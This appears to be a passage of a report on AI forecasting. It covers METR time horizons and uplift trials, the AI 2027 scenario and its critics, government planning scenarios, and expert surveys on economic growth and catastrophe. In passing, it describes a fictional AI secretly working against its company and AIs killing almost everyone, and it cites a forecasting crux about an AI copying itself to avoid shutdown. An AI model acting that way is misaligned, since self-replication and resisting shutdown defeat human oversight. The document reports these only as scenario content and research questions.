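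METR repeated the trial with newer models, and its *Progress Report* (2026) says that these now speed developers up materially, but that the trial design had become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up, because they did not want to work without it. Suppose AI would halve the time on three of a developer's ten tasks and make no difference to the rest. If she withholds those three, the trial will find no effect. Developers had also begun to run several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

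METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) used a design that avoids both problems. Every participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same program, which fine-tunes a model, run faster. METR randomly assigned them to Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with one task, and it didn't measure what people could do without either model. The task also had a clear score, the program's running time, so it is more like the tasks in METR's suite than like choosing a research project.

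How a task is graded matters at least as much as the task itself. METR had maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project, review AI-written changes that had passed automatic tests. The maintainers rejected about half of them, because of poor code quality or because the changes broke the project's conventions. METR has also found that agents' scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result.

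Counting maintainers' rejections as failures could change a horizon drastically. If maintainers rejected half of the successes at every task length, no success rate could exceed 50%, and the model would have no 50% horizon. They probably reject short changes less often than long ones, so the real effect would be smaller. A rejection is also weaker evidence of failure than it seems, since a human contributor would usually read the comments and try again.

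Epoch AI tested six recent models on its own work, including research and data centre analysis. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. Two Claude models did analyse a data centre as well as a contractor would. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings.

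The standard in Hong's test comes from Epoch, a small organisation whose staff know what their colleagues want. A model that had read years of Epoch's drafts and comments might do better. But an economist would still learn more about Epoch's staffing from Hong's test than from any time horizon, because an employer decides whether to use a model's work by comparing it with what the staff produce.

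OpenAI and Google have released time horizons for their own staff's work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares them with extrapolations of METR's trend. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for matching models and 41 times Google's. For the best model from any company, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours on 1 September. That was 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolation between June and October.

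His comparison is weaker than it looks from the ratios, because METR did not measure the 26.7 hours. Forecasters converted scores on Epoch's index into METR's units, and the result is well beyond the 16 hours at which METR's suite stops being reliable. The companies' staff also choose which jobs to give the models, and if they give them the hard ones and do the easy ones themselves, the internal horizon will be too short. But these errors would have to be very large to account for a factor of 33.

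### One quantity or several?

If everyone uses "time horizon" to mean the same quantity, they can all be wrong about it, and a better measurement will correct them all. But if an economist uses the term for a different quantity than METR does, a correction to METR's number may have no bearing on hers.

METR's own measure passes this test within limits. When METR fixed its modelling mistake, every forecast that started from the recent horizons needed a lower starting point. Two evaluators who run the same tasks with the same scaffold can find each other's errors, as the physicists and geometers did with their count of curves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend to allow for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But counting people's failed attempts raised the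 horizons themselves by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Forecasts of the speed of progress are therefore more reliable than forecasts of when a model's time horizon will reach a working month. The estimated speed could still be biased if METR's contractors on the harder tasks were more skilled than those on the easier ones, because the hard tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

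"Time horizon" can also refer to other quantities. One alternative definition is the task length at which the model's success rate crosses the human success rate, instead of a fixed 50%. The discussion *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* applies this definition to Opus 4.5, whose horizon METR puts at 320 minutes. With METR's existing human results, the alternative horizon is 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, because the model had roughly caught up with the people. If better-motivated people would have done about twice as well on the longest tasks, it is 35.9 minutes. These figures can't correct METR's because they measure a different quantity.

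Judged by the five questions that follow from Star and Griesemer's work, the time horizon works as a boundary object among evaluators, statisticians and forecasters. They share rules for recording results, each group has a more precise version for its own purposes, and criticism has led to changes in the tasks, such as METR's new open-ended ones. The horizon works much less well for economists and officials. Economists need data on costs and occupations that METR does not record, and officials mostly use the headline number without a version suited to their own purposes.

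Researchers could test whether the versions measure the same thing. They could take several hundred tasks from real jobs in software, accounting and research, and time both newcomers and people who know the job. They would then run each new generation of models on the tasks, have both a program and the person who needs the work grade the results, and record the cost of the runs and the checking. Each combination of these conditions would give its own horizon.

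Whether the ratio between these horizons stays constant matters more than their size. Suppose a model's horizon is 12 hours by METR's method and 20 minutes on work that an employer would accept. If its successor doubles both, to 24 hours by METR's method and 40 minutes on acceptable work, the ratio is still 36, and the two horizons behave like one quantity in different units. A forecaster could keep METR's doubling time, and an economist could divide METR's horizon by 36 to get the employer's. But if the horizon on acceptable work rises only to 22 minutes while METR's doubles, they are separate quantities, and METR's trend doesn't predict when employers will hand over a day's work.

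The evidence so far suggests, though not firmly, that these are separate quantities. Naam's ratios grew during 2026, and Hong found a 17-point difference between two models that roughly tied on Epoch's index. But Naam relied on a conversion that nobody has tested on tasks that long, and Hong's figures cover only one employer. OpenAI and Google could provide better evidence by using METR's new tasks to test the models whose internal horizons they have published. Anthropic, which has not published internal horizons, could help by doing so.

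## Scenario narratives: do forecasters and policymakers take the same thing from one story?

Few officials will ever extend a time-horizon trend themselves, but some will read a story based on one. The best known is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small American non-profit. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research until its systems surpass people at every task by the end of 2027. *AI 2027* is meant as a prediction, but officials are more likely to want to prepare for the future, and people who do that have traditionally used scenarios differently.

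### Planning and predicting

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, borrowed the word "scenario" from the film business in the 1950s for accounts of how a nuclear war might start. In the early 1970s Pierre Wack and his colleagues brought the method to the oil company Shell. They presented managers with several possible futures, including one in which oil producers restricted supply and prices rose sharply, as happened in 1973.

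None of these futures was a prediction. Suppose a refinery would make money in three futures and bankrupt its owner in a fourth. The managers might build a smaller refinery without agreeing on how likely the fourth future is.

A forecaster's scenario describes the single path its writer thinks most likely, in enough detail for others to check later. In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, wrote one that ran to 2026. He foresaw training runs costing $100 million and American controls on chip exports, but he also got many things wrong.

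### How the team wrote AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content of *AI 2027*. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting programme. They wrote the scenario in order, covering a few months at a time, then discarded the draft and did it again.

AI 2027 mostly extends trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores for 2025 and 2026. After that, the plot depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, expressed as a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. OpenBrain, a fictional company in the scenario, reaches 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. At 100, research that would have taken five to ten years takes 18 to 37 days, then runs into the same physical limits that ordinary research would have reached.

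The team also learned from about 25 tabletop exercises. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, 8 to 14 people play for four hours, and the game opens in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms human programmers and China has stolen a copy. Players have included congressional staffers, journalists and researchers from the leading AI companies. Some games end with a misaligned superintelligence and a few with a world war. More than 100 people commented on drafts of the scenario, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more entertaining.

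In the scenario AI 2027, a whistleblower reveals in October 2027 that the newest system built by OpenBrain, a fictional AI company, is probably working against the company. The story then splits into two endings, one in which OpenBrain races on and the AIs eventually kill almost everyone, and another in which it slows down and people stay in control. The team wrote the racing ending first because it seemed more plausible, and said that neither ending was a recommendation.

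The team was open about its doubts but put many of them in explanatory boxes outside the narrative. In one box, it says that AI's progress from doing most of an engineer's job to surpassing everyone, which takes a year in the story, could happen five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years. A reader who skips the boxes gets a plot dated month by month with no ranges.

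### The year in the title

The team chose 2027 because it was the most likely single year, or mode. The median, the date by which an event has a 50% chance of having happened, was later. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might give AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with the rest spread over later years. Her mode is 2027 and her median falls in 2029, but she gives an 80% chance that AGI will not arrive in 2027.

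The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the two main forecasters' median dates for AGI, which they define as an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when the story came out | 2028 | 2031 |
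| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The two men signed the same story with medians three years apart, and nobody could guess that from the plot.

The Guardian and others wrongly implied that the team had been confident about 2027. They also compared the old mode, 2027, with a new median, December 2030, which made Kokotajlo's forecast seem to have moved by about three and a half years when his median had moved by about two and a half. Some journalists attributed the website's dates, which came from Lifland's settings, to Kokotajlo. The project admitted that it had not displayed its medians prominently, and it has since added a note to the story's foreword.

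### A dispute over the curve

In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that pseudonym, criticised the calculations behind the story at length in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. titotal objected mainly to the assumption that time horizons might grow faster than exponentially. In one version of the project's model, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

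Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The time needed for *n* doublings is then

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

However large *n* gets, the total never reaches 45 months, so the model predicts an infinite time horizon in under four years. The starting point also has little effect. An AI with a 15-minute horizon needs about 9.4 doublings to reach a working month of 167 hours, which takes 28 months. An AI with a one-second horizon, 900 times shorter, takes 39 months, only 11 months longer. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the difference would be 44 months.

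Lifland had updated the model shortly before the critique appeared, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied. Lifland replied that even a flawed model was worth publishing if it was the least bad one available, because it let others see and criticise the reasoning. The forum post *The practical value of flawed models* makes a similar defence, although its writer had set the chance of faster-than-exponential growth to roughly zero when he ran the simulation himself. According to *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, much of the disagreement is about how closely such a model has to match past data.

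The dispute had some effect. By July Lifland had moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model and partly because METR had found that AI slowed experienced developers down. He had already allowed for errors in the model by putting his own date for an AI that outperforms human programmers at 2030, later than the model's date. He now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth. The forecasters and their critic could correct one another because both could run the code, and nobody could have found the 10% assumption by reading the story.

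### How the predictions have fared

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the story's predictions for 2025 by comparing how fast each quantity had changed with how fast it changed in the story. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, they estimated that the real pace, averaged over categories, was 58% to 66% of the story's. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, but they thought this was a worse guide. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, rose more slowly than they had expected.

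By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70% to 90%. Some of that improvement may be because they stopped counting the benchmark predictions for mid-2025. They also chose the measures and did the grading themselves.

The technical predictions did better than the political ones. The section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was close to what happened. But in the story China's leader nationalises AI research in mid-2026, and the team has seen no sign of this. Their largest error was in predicting how many Americans would name AI as an important problem in surveys. An official who wants to know how governments and voters will react is therefore relying on the story's less accurate predictions.

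The forecasters' dates have since moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

The team now relies less on time horizons and more on uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. In their simplest version, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. With the other two numbers unchanged, the uplift of 4 that Anthropic staff estimated in a survey gives September 2027, and the lowest estimate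 that Kokotajlo considers, 1.04, gives spring 2030.

### What the vice president took from it

Vice President JD Vance is the official whose reading of the story is best documented. In May 2025, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination" (Douthat, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, 2025). A week later he interviewed Vance in Rome about several subjects, including AI, immigration and trade (Metacast, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, 2025). Vance said that he had read Kokotajlo's paper.

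Vance was fairly relaxed about jobs. He pointed out that people had expected cash machines to put bank tellers out of work, but that there were more tellers afterwards, doing slightly different work. Douthat also asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well.

The second answer is close to the choice that OpenBrain's leaders face in October 2027, when their Chinese rival is two months behind. The first answer does not fit the story. Bank tellers kept their jobs because there was work the machines couldn't do, but in the story no such work is left by the end of 2027. Vance's answers to Douthat don't show whether he understood this premise and rejected it or didn't take it in.

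A reader can take the central dilemma from the story without accepting its technical assumptions or its ending. US policymakers may not even have needed the story to see that dilemma, because they were worrying about competition with China long before 2025.

In September 2026, Kokotajlo told senators there was about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He asked for more transparency and for companies to spend less of their compute on automating research. He didn't mention AI 2027 in his five-minute talk. A senator could have doubted his estimate but would have had little trouble telling what he was claiming.

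The tabletop exercise may connect forecasters and officials better than the text does. The AI Futures Project does not call either one a boundary object, but the exercise has some of the features that Star and Griesemer described. Forecasters and staffers take part together, each with their own concerns, and what the players did helped shape the story. But players start with a superhuman programmer already built, and a staffer who spends four hours deciding how to respond to it may come to treat it as a fact, although its arrival date is among the things the forecasters are least sure of.

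### Why detail persuades

Adding detail to a description of an event can't make the event more likely, because two things can't happen together more often than either one happens. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, showed that added detail can still make the event seem more likely. In their best-known example, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination, and 85% judged "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" more probable than "bank teller".

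Experts made the same kind of mistake. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14% on average. Another group put the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension at 0.47%. The invasion gave the second group a reason for the break, and their estimate was more than three times as high.

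Neither group saw the other's question, just as readers of AI 2027 do not also see a bare list of its claims. The result does not show that 0.47% was too high. The first group may have set its figure too low because nobody in it had thought of an invasion. The AI Futures Project similarly defends detailed stories by saying that writing one makes the team notice that a possibility is more or less likely than it had thought.

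A long story is still improbable as a whole. If each of ten turns in a plot has a 70% chance given the earlier ones, the full path has a chance of about 3%. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that the team tried to choose the most likely course for the main points, but that any single detail was unlikely. He thought there was perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that AIs would have the particular goals they have in the story.

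Tversky and Kahneman also found a partial remedy. They asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% of respondents gave the second group the larger figure. When asked instead how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% did. Forecasters could similarly ask readers how many of 100 possible futures would include a company automating its research by a given year.

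### Five futures from the British government

The British Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, published a set of planning scenarios in October 2023, shortly before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Officials wrote them with advice from outside experts. They combined five uncertainties, including how capable AI becomes, who controls it and how countries get on, into five versions of 2030.

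In one scenario, a laboratory launches a service it calls AGI, and the evidence seems to support the name. In another, criminals and hostile states misuse many moderately capable systems. In a third, automation in some industries causes a public backlash, and in a fourth, highly autonomous open models behave unpredictably. In the last, "AI Disappoints", progress is slow and most uses are narrow. The office attached no probabilities to the scenarios and said they were not predictions.

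A journalist can't turn this set into a headline that names a year, and an official who expects little from AI can still use it to test a policy. But nobody can grade it as Lifland and Kokotajlo graded theirs, because almost any outcome will resemble one of the five. Readers may also assume that the five scenarios are equally likely, or pay attention only to the one that suits their department.

*Advanced AI possible futures*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, has five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios are based on whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer or several dominate. Comparing the two endings lets readers see what a decision might change, but ten endings are hard to remember.

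The AI Futures Project has moved towards planning. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, tells a story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence to 2040, and the project describes that story as a recommendation. Lawfare calls the approach "scenario scrutiny", which means testing a policy by working out in detail how it would play out. Axios' *First look* (2026) correctly reported the story as a proposal, so a writer can get a story's purpose across by stating it plainly. It is less clear whether officials will read *AI 2040*, and a commenter in a forum thread thought much of it too strange to persuade politicians.

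### Checking what readers understood

Experiments on readers have mostly used shorter texts. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed headlines about AI to 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Headlines about threats to human survival made readers more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms such as bias. Hoes and Gilardi measured how worried readers were, but not what readers thought the writers had claimed.

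Researchers could test this by comparing what forecasters meant with what readers understood. The AI Futures Project's forecasters would first write down what they had claimed in April 2025, such as the chance they gave to AGI arriving by the end of 2027. Congressional staffers, economists and engineers would then read either the full story or a two-page list of its claims with probabilities, and say what chance they thought the forecasters had given. They would also give their own estimate, so that researchers could distinguish disagreeing with the forecast from misreading it.

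The staffers should also be asked whether the crisis would still come in October 2027 if AI made OpenBrain's research only 10% faster. A reader who understands how the plot works will say that it would come later, if at all. If most staffers say that it would still come on time, they have learned the date from the story but not the reason for it.

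## Fixing the wording: how much expert disagreement remains?

An economist who doubts that AI will transform the economy and an engineer who expects it to may be picturing different machines. Researchers can check by describing one machine in detail, without words such as "AGI", and asking both what would happen if it existed. Karger and colleagues did roughly this in their survey on the economic effects of AI, where respondents forecast the economy from a page of listed abilities instead of a label. Their design works much like Chalmers's method of elimination, though they don't mention him.

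The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict events, ran the survey between October 2025 and February 2026. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the public. The survey took them about eight hours on average. The economists are an imperfect sample of their profession, since most of those invited did not take part and only two of the 69 came from the team's list of well-known economists. To compensate, the team gave more weight to experienced and North American economists, who had been less likely to respond.

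### Three versions of 2030

Each scenario describes what AI could do by the end of 2030, whether or not people use it that way. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes with occasional help. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take up to five days, and it can draft novels that publishers would accept after normal editing. In the rapid scenario, no freelance programmer can outperform AI. AI can also write a prizewinning novel, negotiate the film contract and run the studio, while robots can wash dishes and fix plumbing in any home in the world.

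On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. They then forecast the economy, both overall and assuming each scenario came true. The other groups did the same. The table gives the median forecasts overall and for the rapid scenario.

| Group | Annual growth, 2045–49, overall | Same, if progress is rapid | Adults in the labour force, 2050, overall | Same, if progress is rapid |
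|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Growth averaged about 2.4% a year in the five years before the survey. The extra percentage point that economists expect under rapid progress would make the US economy about 25% larger by 2050 than it would otherwise be. That is a large gain, but the growth rate would still be far below the 30% a year that some researchers consider possible. The two groups also agree more than their reputations suggest, because although AI experts expect faster growth than economists do, their median for the rapid scenario is closer to the economists' than to 30%.

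### Pace or effects?

One economist had argued in 2025 that forecasters largely agree about the economics and differ over how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance of the economists' forecasts, which measures how widely the forecasts spread. For an outcome Y, such as growth,

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | scenario)] + Var(E[Y | scenario])

The first term is the average spread that remains when the scenario is known. The second is the spread that comes from not knowing which scenario will happen. Karger and colleagues split each term again to separate each economist's uncertainty about her own forecast from the differences between economists.

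| Where the spread comes from | Growth, 2025–29 | Labour force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the effects of a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Differences between economists about those effects | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Differences between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

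For both outcomes, almost all the disagreement between economists is about what capable AI would do to the economy. For growth, though, most of the total spread comes from each economist's own uncertainty, and disagreement accounts for only about a sixth.

Differing views on the pace of AI matter little here. The middle half of economists gave the rapid scenario a probability between 6.7% and 20%. The median growth forecast for 2025–29 was 2.6% in the moderate scenario and 3.3% in the rapid one, so moving 13 percentage points of probability from moderate to rapid adds about 0.1 percentage points to expected growth. Within the rapid scenario, the middle half of growth forecasts ran from 2.9% to 4.5%, a gap of 1.6 percentage points.

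The result therefore depends on the economists' belief that rapid progress would add less than a point to growth. For someone who expected rapid progress to bring 30% growth, the same 13 points of probability would add about 3.6 points to expected growth, and the pace of AI would matter a great deal. A survey of such people might well support the claim that Karger and colleagues rejected.

Their method also understates disagreement about the pace of AI progress. They asked for a full range of outcomes only overall and for the rapid scenario, so they had to treat slow and moderate progress as one scenario. But economists disagreed most about how likely each of those two was. The middle half gave slow progress a probability between 17% and 60%, and the median growth forecasts were 2.0% for slow progress and 2.6% for moderate. Shifting that much probability between the two scenarios changes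 expected growth by about 0.26 percentage points, which the calculation counts as disagreement about effects. Correcting this would make the split between pace and effects less lopsided but wouldn't reverse it, because forecasts within each scenario differ by more.

### Did everyone read the same scenario?

Karger and colleagues concede that respondents may have pictured the same scenario differently, since each scenario combines office work, research and robotics. From the written explanations, they found that people who departed from the text mostly assumed faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. They take this consistency as a sign that ambiguity had little effect. But an economist who leaves the plumbing robot out of the rapid scenario will probably forecast less growth than one who keeps it in. If only some economists leave it out, the difference in how they read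 the scenario will be counted as a disagreement about economics.

The institute had already had trouble with these scenarios in an earlier survey, its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its first report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. The physicist who criticised the calculations behind *AI 2027* pointed out that nobody had asked the experts for that chance. As titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed, people could easily confuse three questions:

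1. How likely is rapid progress?
2. How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice in 2030?
3. What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The survey asked the third question, a footnote described the second, and the main text reported the answers as if they were to the first. The answers can differ a lot. Suppose an expert thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance, and that the panel would announce it 90% of the time if it had happened and 20% of the time if it had not. Her answer to the second question should be 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question.

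The team corrected the report, and a note in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records the change. The 2026 survey asked economists the second question and told them to allow for disagreement on the panel. The institute can score these answers in 2030 because it can count a panel's votes, though it can't observe "rapid progress" directly. However, the 14% is not quite the economists' own probability of rapid progress. An economist who thinks rapid progress has only a 5% chance, and that the panel has a 10% chance of being wrong whether or not it happens, should also answer 14%. titotal suggested asking experts for their own belief as well as the panel's verdict, which would show how far the two differ.

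Readers also disagreed about the slow scenario, where the scale begins. A commenter on titotal's post objected that even this scenario was too ambitious, because forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable household robot until 2032. The survey's team had also met people who thought the slow scenario had already come true.

These problems affect the probabilities of the scenarios more than the forecasts within them. The 14% is an unreliable measure of what economists believe. The 3.5% growth forecast is more reliable, because an economist can forecast the effects of a machine described to her without guessing how a panel will vote.

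### One change of wording, 69 years

Similar wordings can also make experts appear to disagree when they don't. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated the same for every occupation, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

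These forecasts are now dated, but the 69-year gap between them still matters. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The researchers assigned respondents to the two questions at random, so the groups should have held much the same beliefs about AI, and the gap must come from the questions. "Task" may have made people think of a test with a clear answer. The question about occupations followed others about particular jobs, such as surgeon, and may have made people think of patients, hospitals and responsibility.

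Other forecasts depend even more on how researchers ask the question. In another 2023 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people how likely human extinction was by 2100. The median answer was 5% when they replied with a percentage. When they completed the phrase "1 in ..." and saw examples of unlikely events, such as a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million.

A detailed scenario reduces this problem, but Karger and colleagues gave everyone the same scenario texts, so they could not measure how much the forecasts depended on the wording. They could do so by giving half of the economists a list of tasks that AI can perform and the other half a list of occupations. If the two halves forecast very different growth for what is meant to be the same level of AI, some of what looks like expert judgment is a reaction to the wording.

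### From 0.1% to 30% a year

If economists read the scenarios in roughly the same way, something else must explain why their growth forecasts differ so widely. Much of the range comes from two numbers, the share of work that AI takes over and how long that takes. Suppose AI does a share *s* of all working hours at no cost, the workers it replaces move to the remaining tasks, and the economy needs every kind of task in fixed proportions. Output then rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s).

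| Share of hours AI takes over | Output multiplies by | Extra growth a year, if it takes 10 years | Extra growth a year, if it takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 2 | 7.2% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 10 | 26% | 8% |

The same economic theory can produce both the top-right and the bottom-left figures in this table. Acemoglu's forecast is lower than any of them because he expects AI to affect only a small share of tasks and to cut their cost modestly. The formula also assumes that a redundant bookkeeper can become a nurse or an electrician. If she leaves the labour force instead, output rises by less.

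The survey's respondents may disagree about this last point. Sixteen economists forecast growth of at least 5% a year by 2030 under rapid progress. Their median forecast for the labour force in 2050 was 46.6% of adults, compared with 58% among the other economists. The gap was wider among superforecasters, with medians of 30% in the high-growth group and 59% among the rest, though the high-growth group had only ten people. Respondents who expect the most growth seem to picture AI that replaces workers, while the others seem to picture AI that still needs them.

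Institutions affect how long the change takes. The economists who expected modest growth most often cited slow and uneven adoption, and pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power stations and data centres. Even if AI could do most tasks better than people by 2030, the median economist expected workers to use generative AI in only 24% of their working hours that year, up from about 3% in 2024.

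That figure helps explain a contrast between the survey and a recent model from the Anthropic Institute. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) combine one description of the economy with three paths for AI. On the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. On the extreme path, it performs almost half of today's cognitive work by then, and growth reaches 15% a year. The survey's rapid scenario seems to describe a more powerful AI than the extreme path does, yet economists expected it to bring growth of only 3.3% by 2030.

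The two descriptions differ more than they seem to, because Jones and colleagues specify the work that AI *performs* and Karger and colleagues the work that it *could* perform. Someone who believes that firms will take many years to use what AI can do might accept both forecasts. But a reader who knew only the headline numbers would think that the two teams disagreed about how an economy works.

The highest growth forecasts need AI to speed up discovery as well. Taking over existing work raises output once, however large the rise is, whereas better ideas can keep raising it. A common model of research is

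new ideas per year = δ × R^λ × A^φ

Here A is the stock of ideas, which sets productivity, and R is the amount of research. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and φ is positive if old ideas make new ones easier to find and negative if the easiest ones have already been found. The constant δ sets the scale. While people do the research, R grows slowly and so does the economy. If machines can do the research, firms can buy more of it as the economy grows, and R rises in step with A. The growth rate of ideas is then proportional to A^(λ + φ − 1).

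Growth now accelerates if λ + φ is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. With λ at 0.75 and φ at 0.5, every doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 19%. With φ at zero and λ unchanged, every doubling lowers it by about 16%. This leaves out investment in more machines, which strengthens the feedback, and shortages of chips for experiments, which weaken it. Economists estimated λ and φ from research done by people, and the estimates may not hold for research done by machines.

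Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, describe a model that Epoch AI built to bring economists and AI practitioners closer together. In the model, AI-driven growth took off more easily than expected. However, Karger and colleagues cite a review of the arguments for explosive growth that gives such growth about a 50% chance by 2100, even assuming that AI could replace human labour broadly. The people who take 30% growth most seriously are therefore still far from agreed that it will happen.

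### Eight weeks of argument about catastrophe

Forecasts of catastrophe differ even more than forecasts of growth. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Its 22 participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similar collapse, by 2100. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were worried experts, whom the institute found through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert spent 31.

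The two groups' forecasts hardly moved. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Many of those who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their views the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would take a real demonstration more seriously than a theoretical argument, and the worried group would relax somewhat if years passed without one. Even so, the institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

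Spelling out the terms revealed a good deal of agreement. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They were also asked a broader question, which covered the next thousand years and counted a large fall in population or very low well-being as well as extinction. The sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. The worried group's forecast was therefore only a third higher, whereas on the narrower question about 2100 it had been more than 150 times the sceptics'.

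Experts still disagree about time and control. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. This is hardly a difference in wording, since a government that believed the 2045 date would act now, while one that believed the 2450 date could reasonably leave the matter to later governments.

The different dates reflected different habits of reasoning. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the extinctions, such as those of many large mammals, that followed the arrival of a more intelligent species, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. Both sides can state these starting points clearly, so they aren't bedrock in Chalmers's sense, but no single observation before 2030 is likely to settle which historical pattern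 is the better guide.

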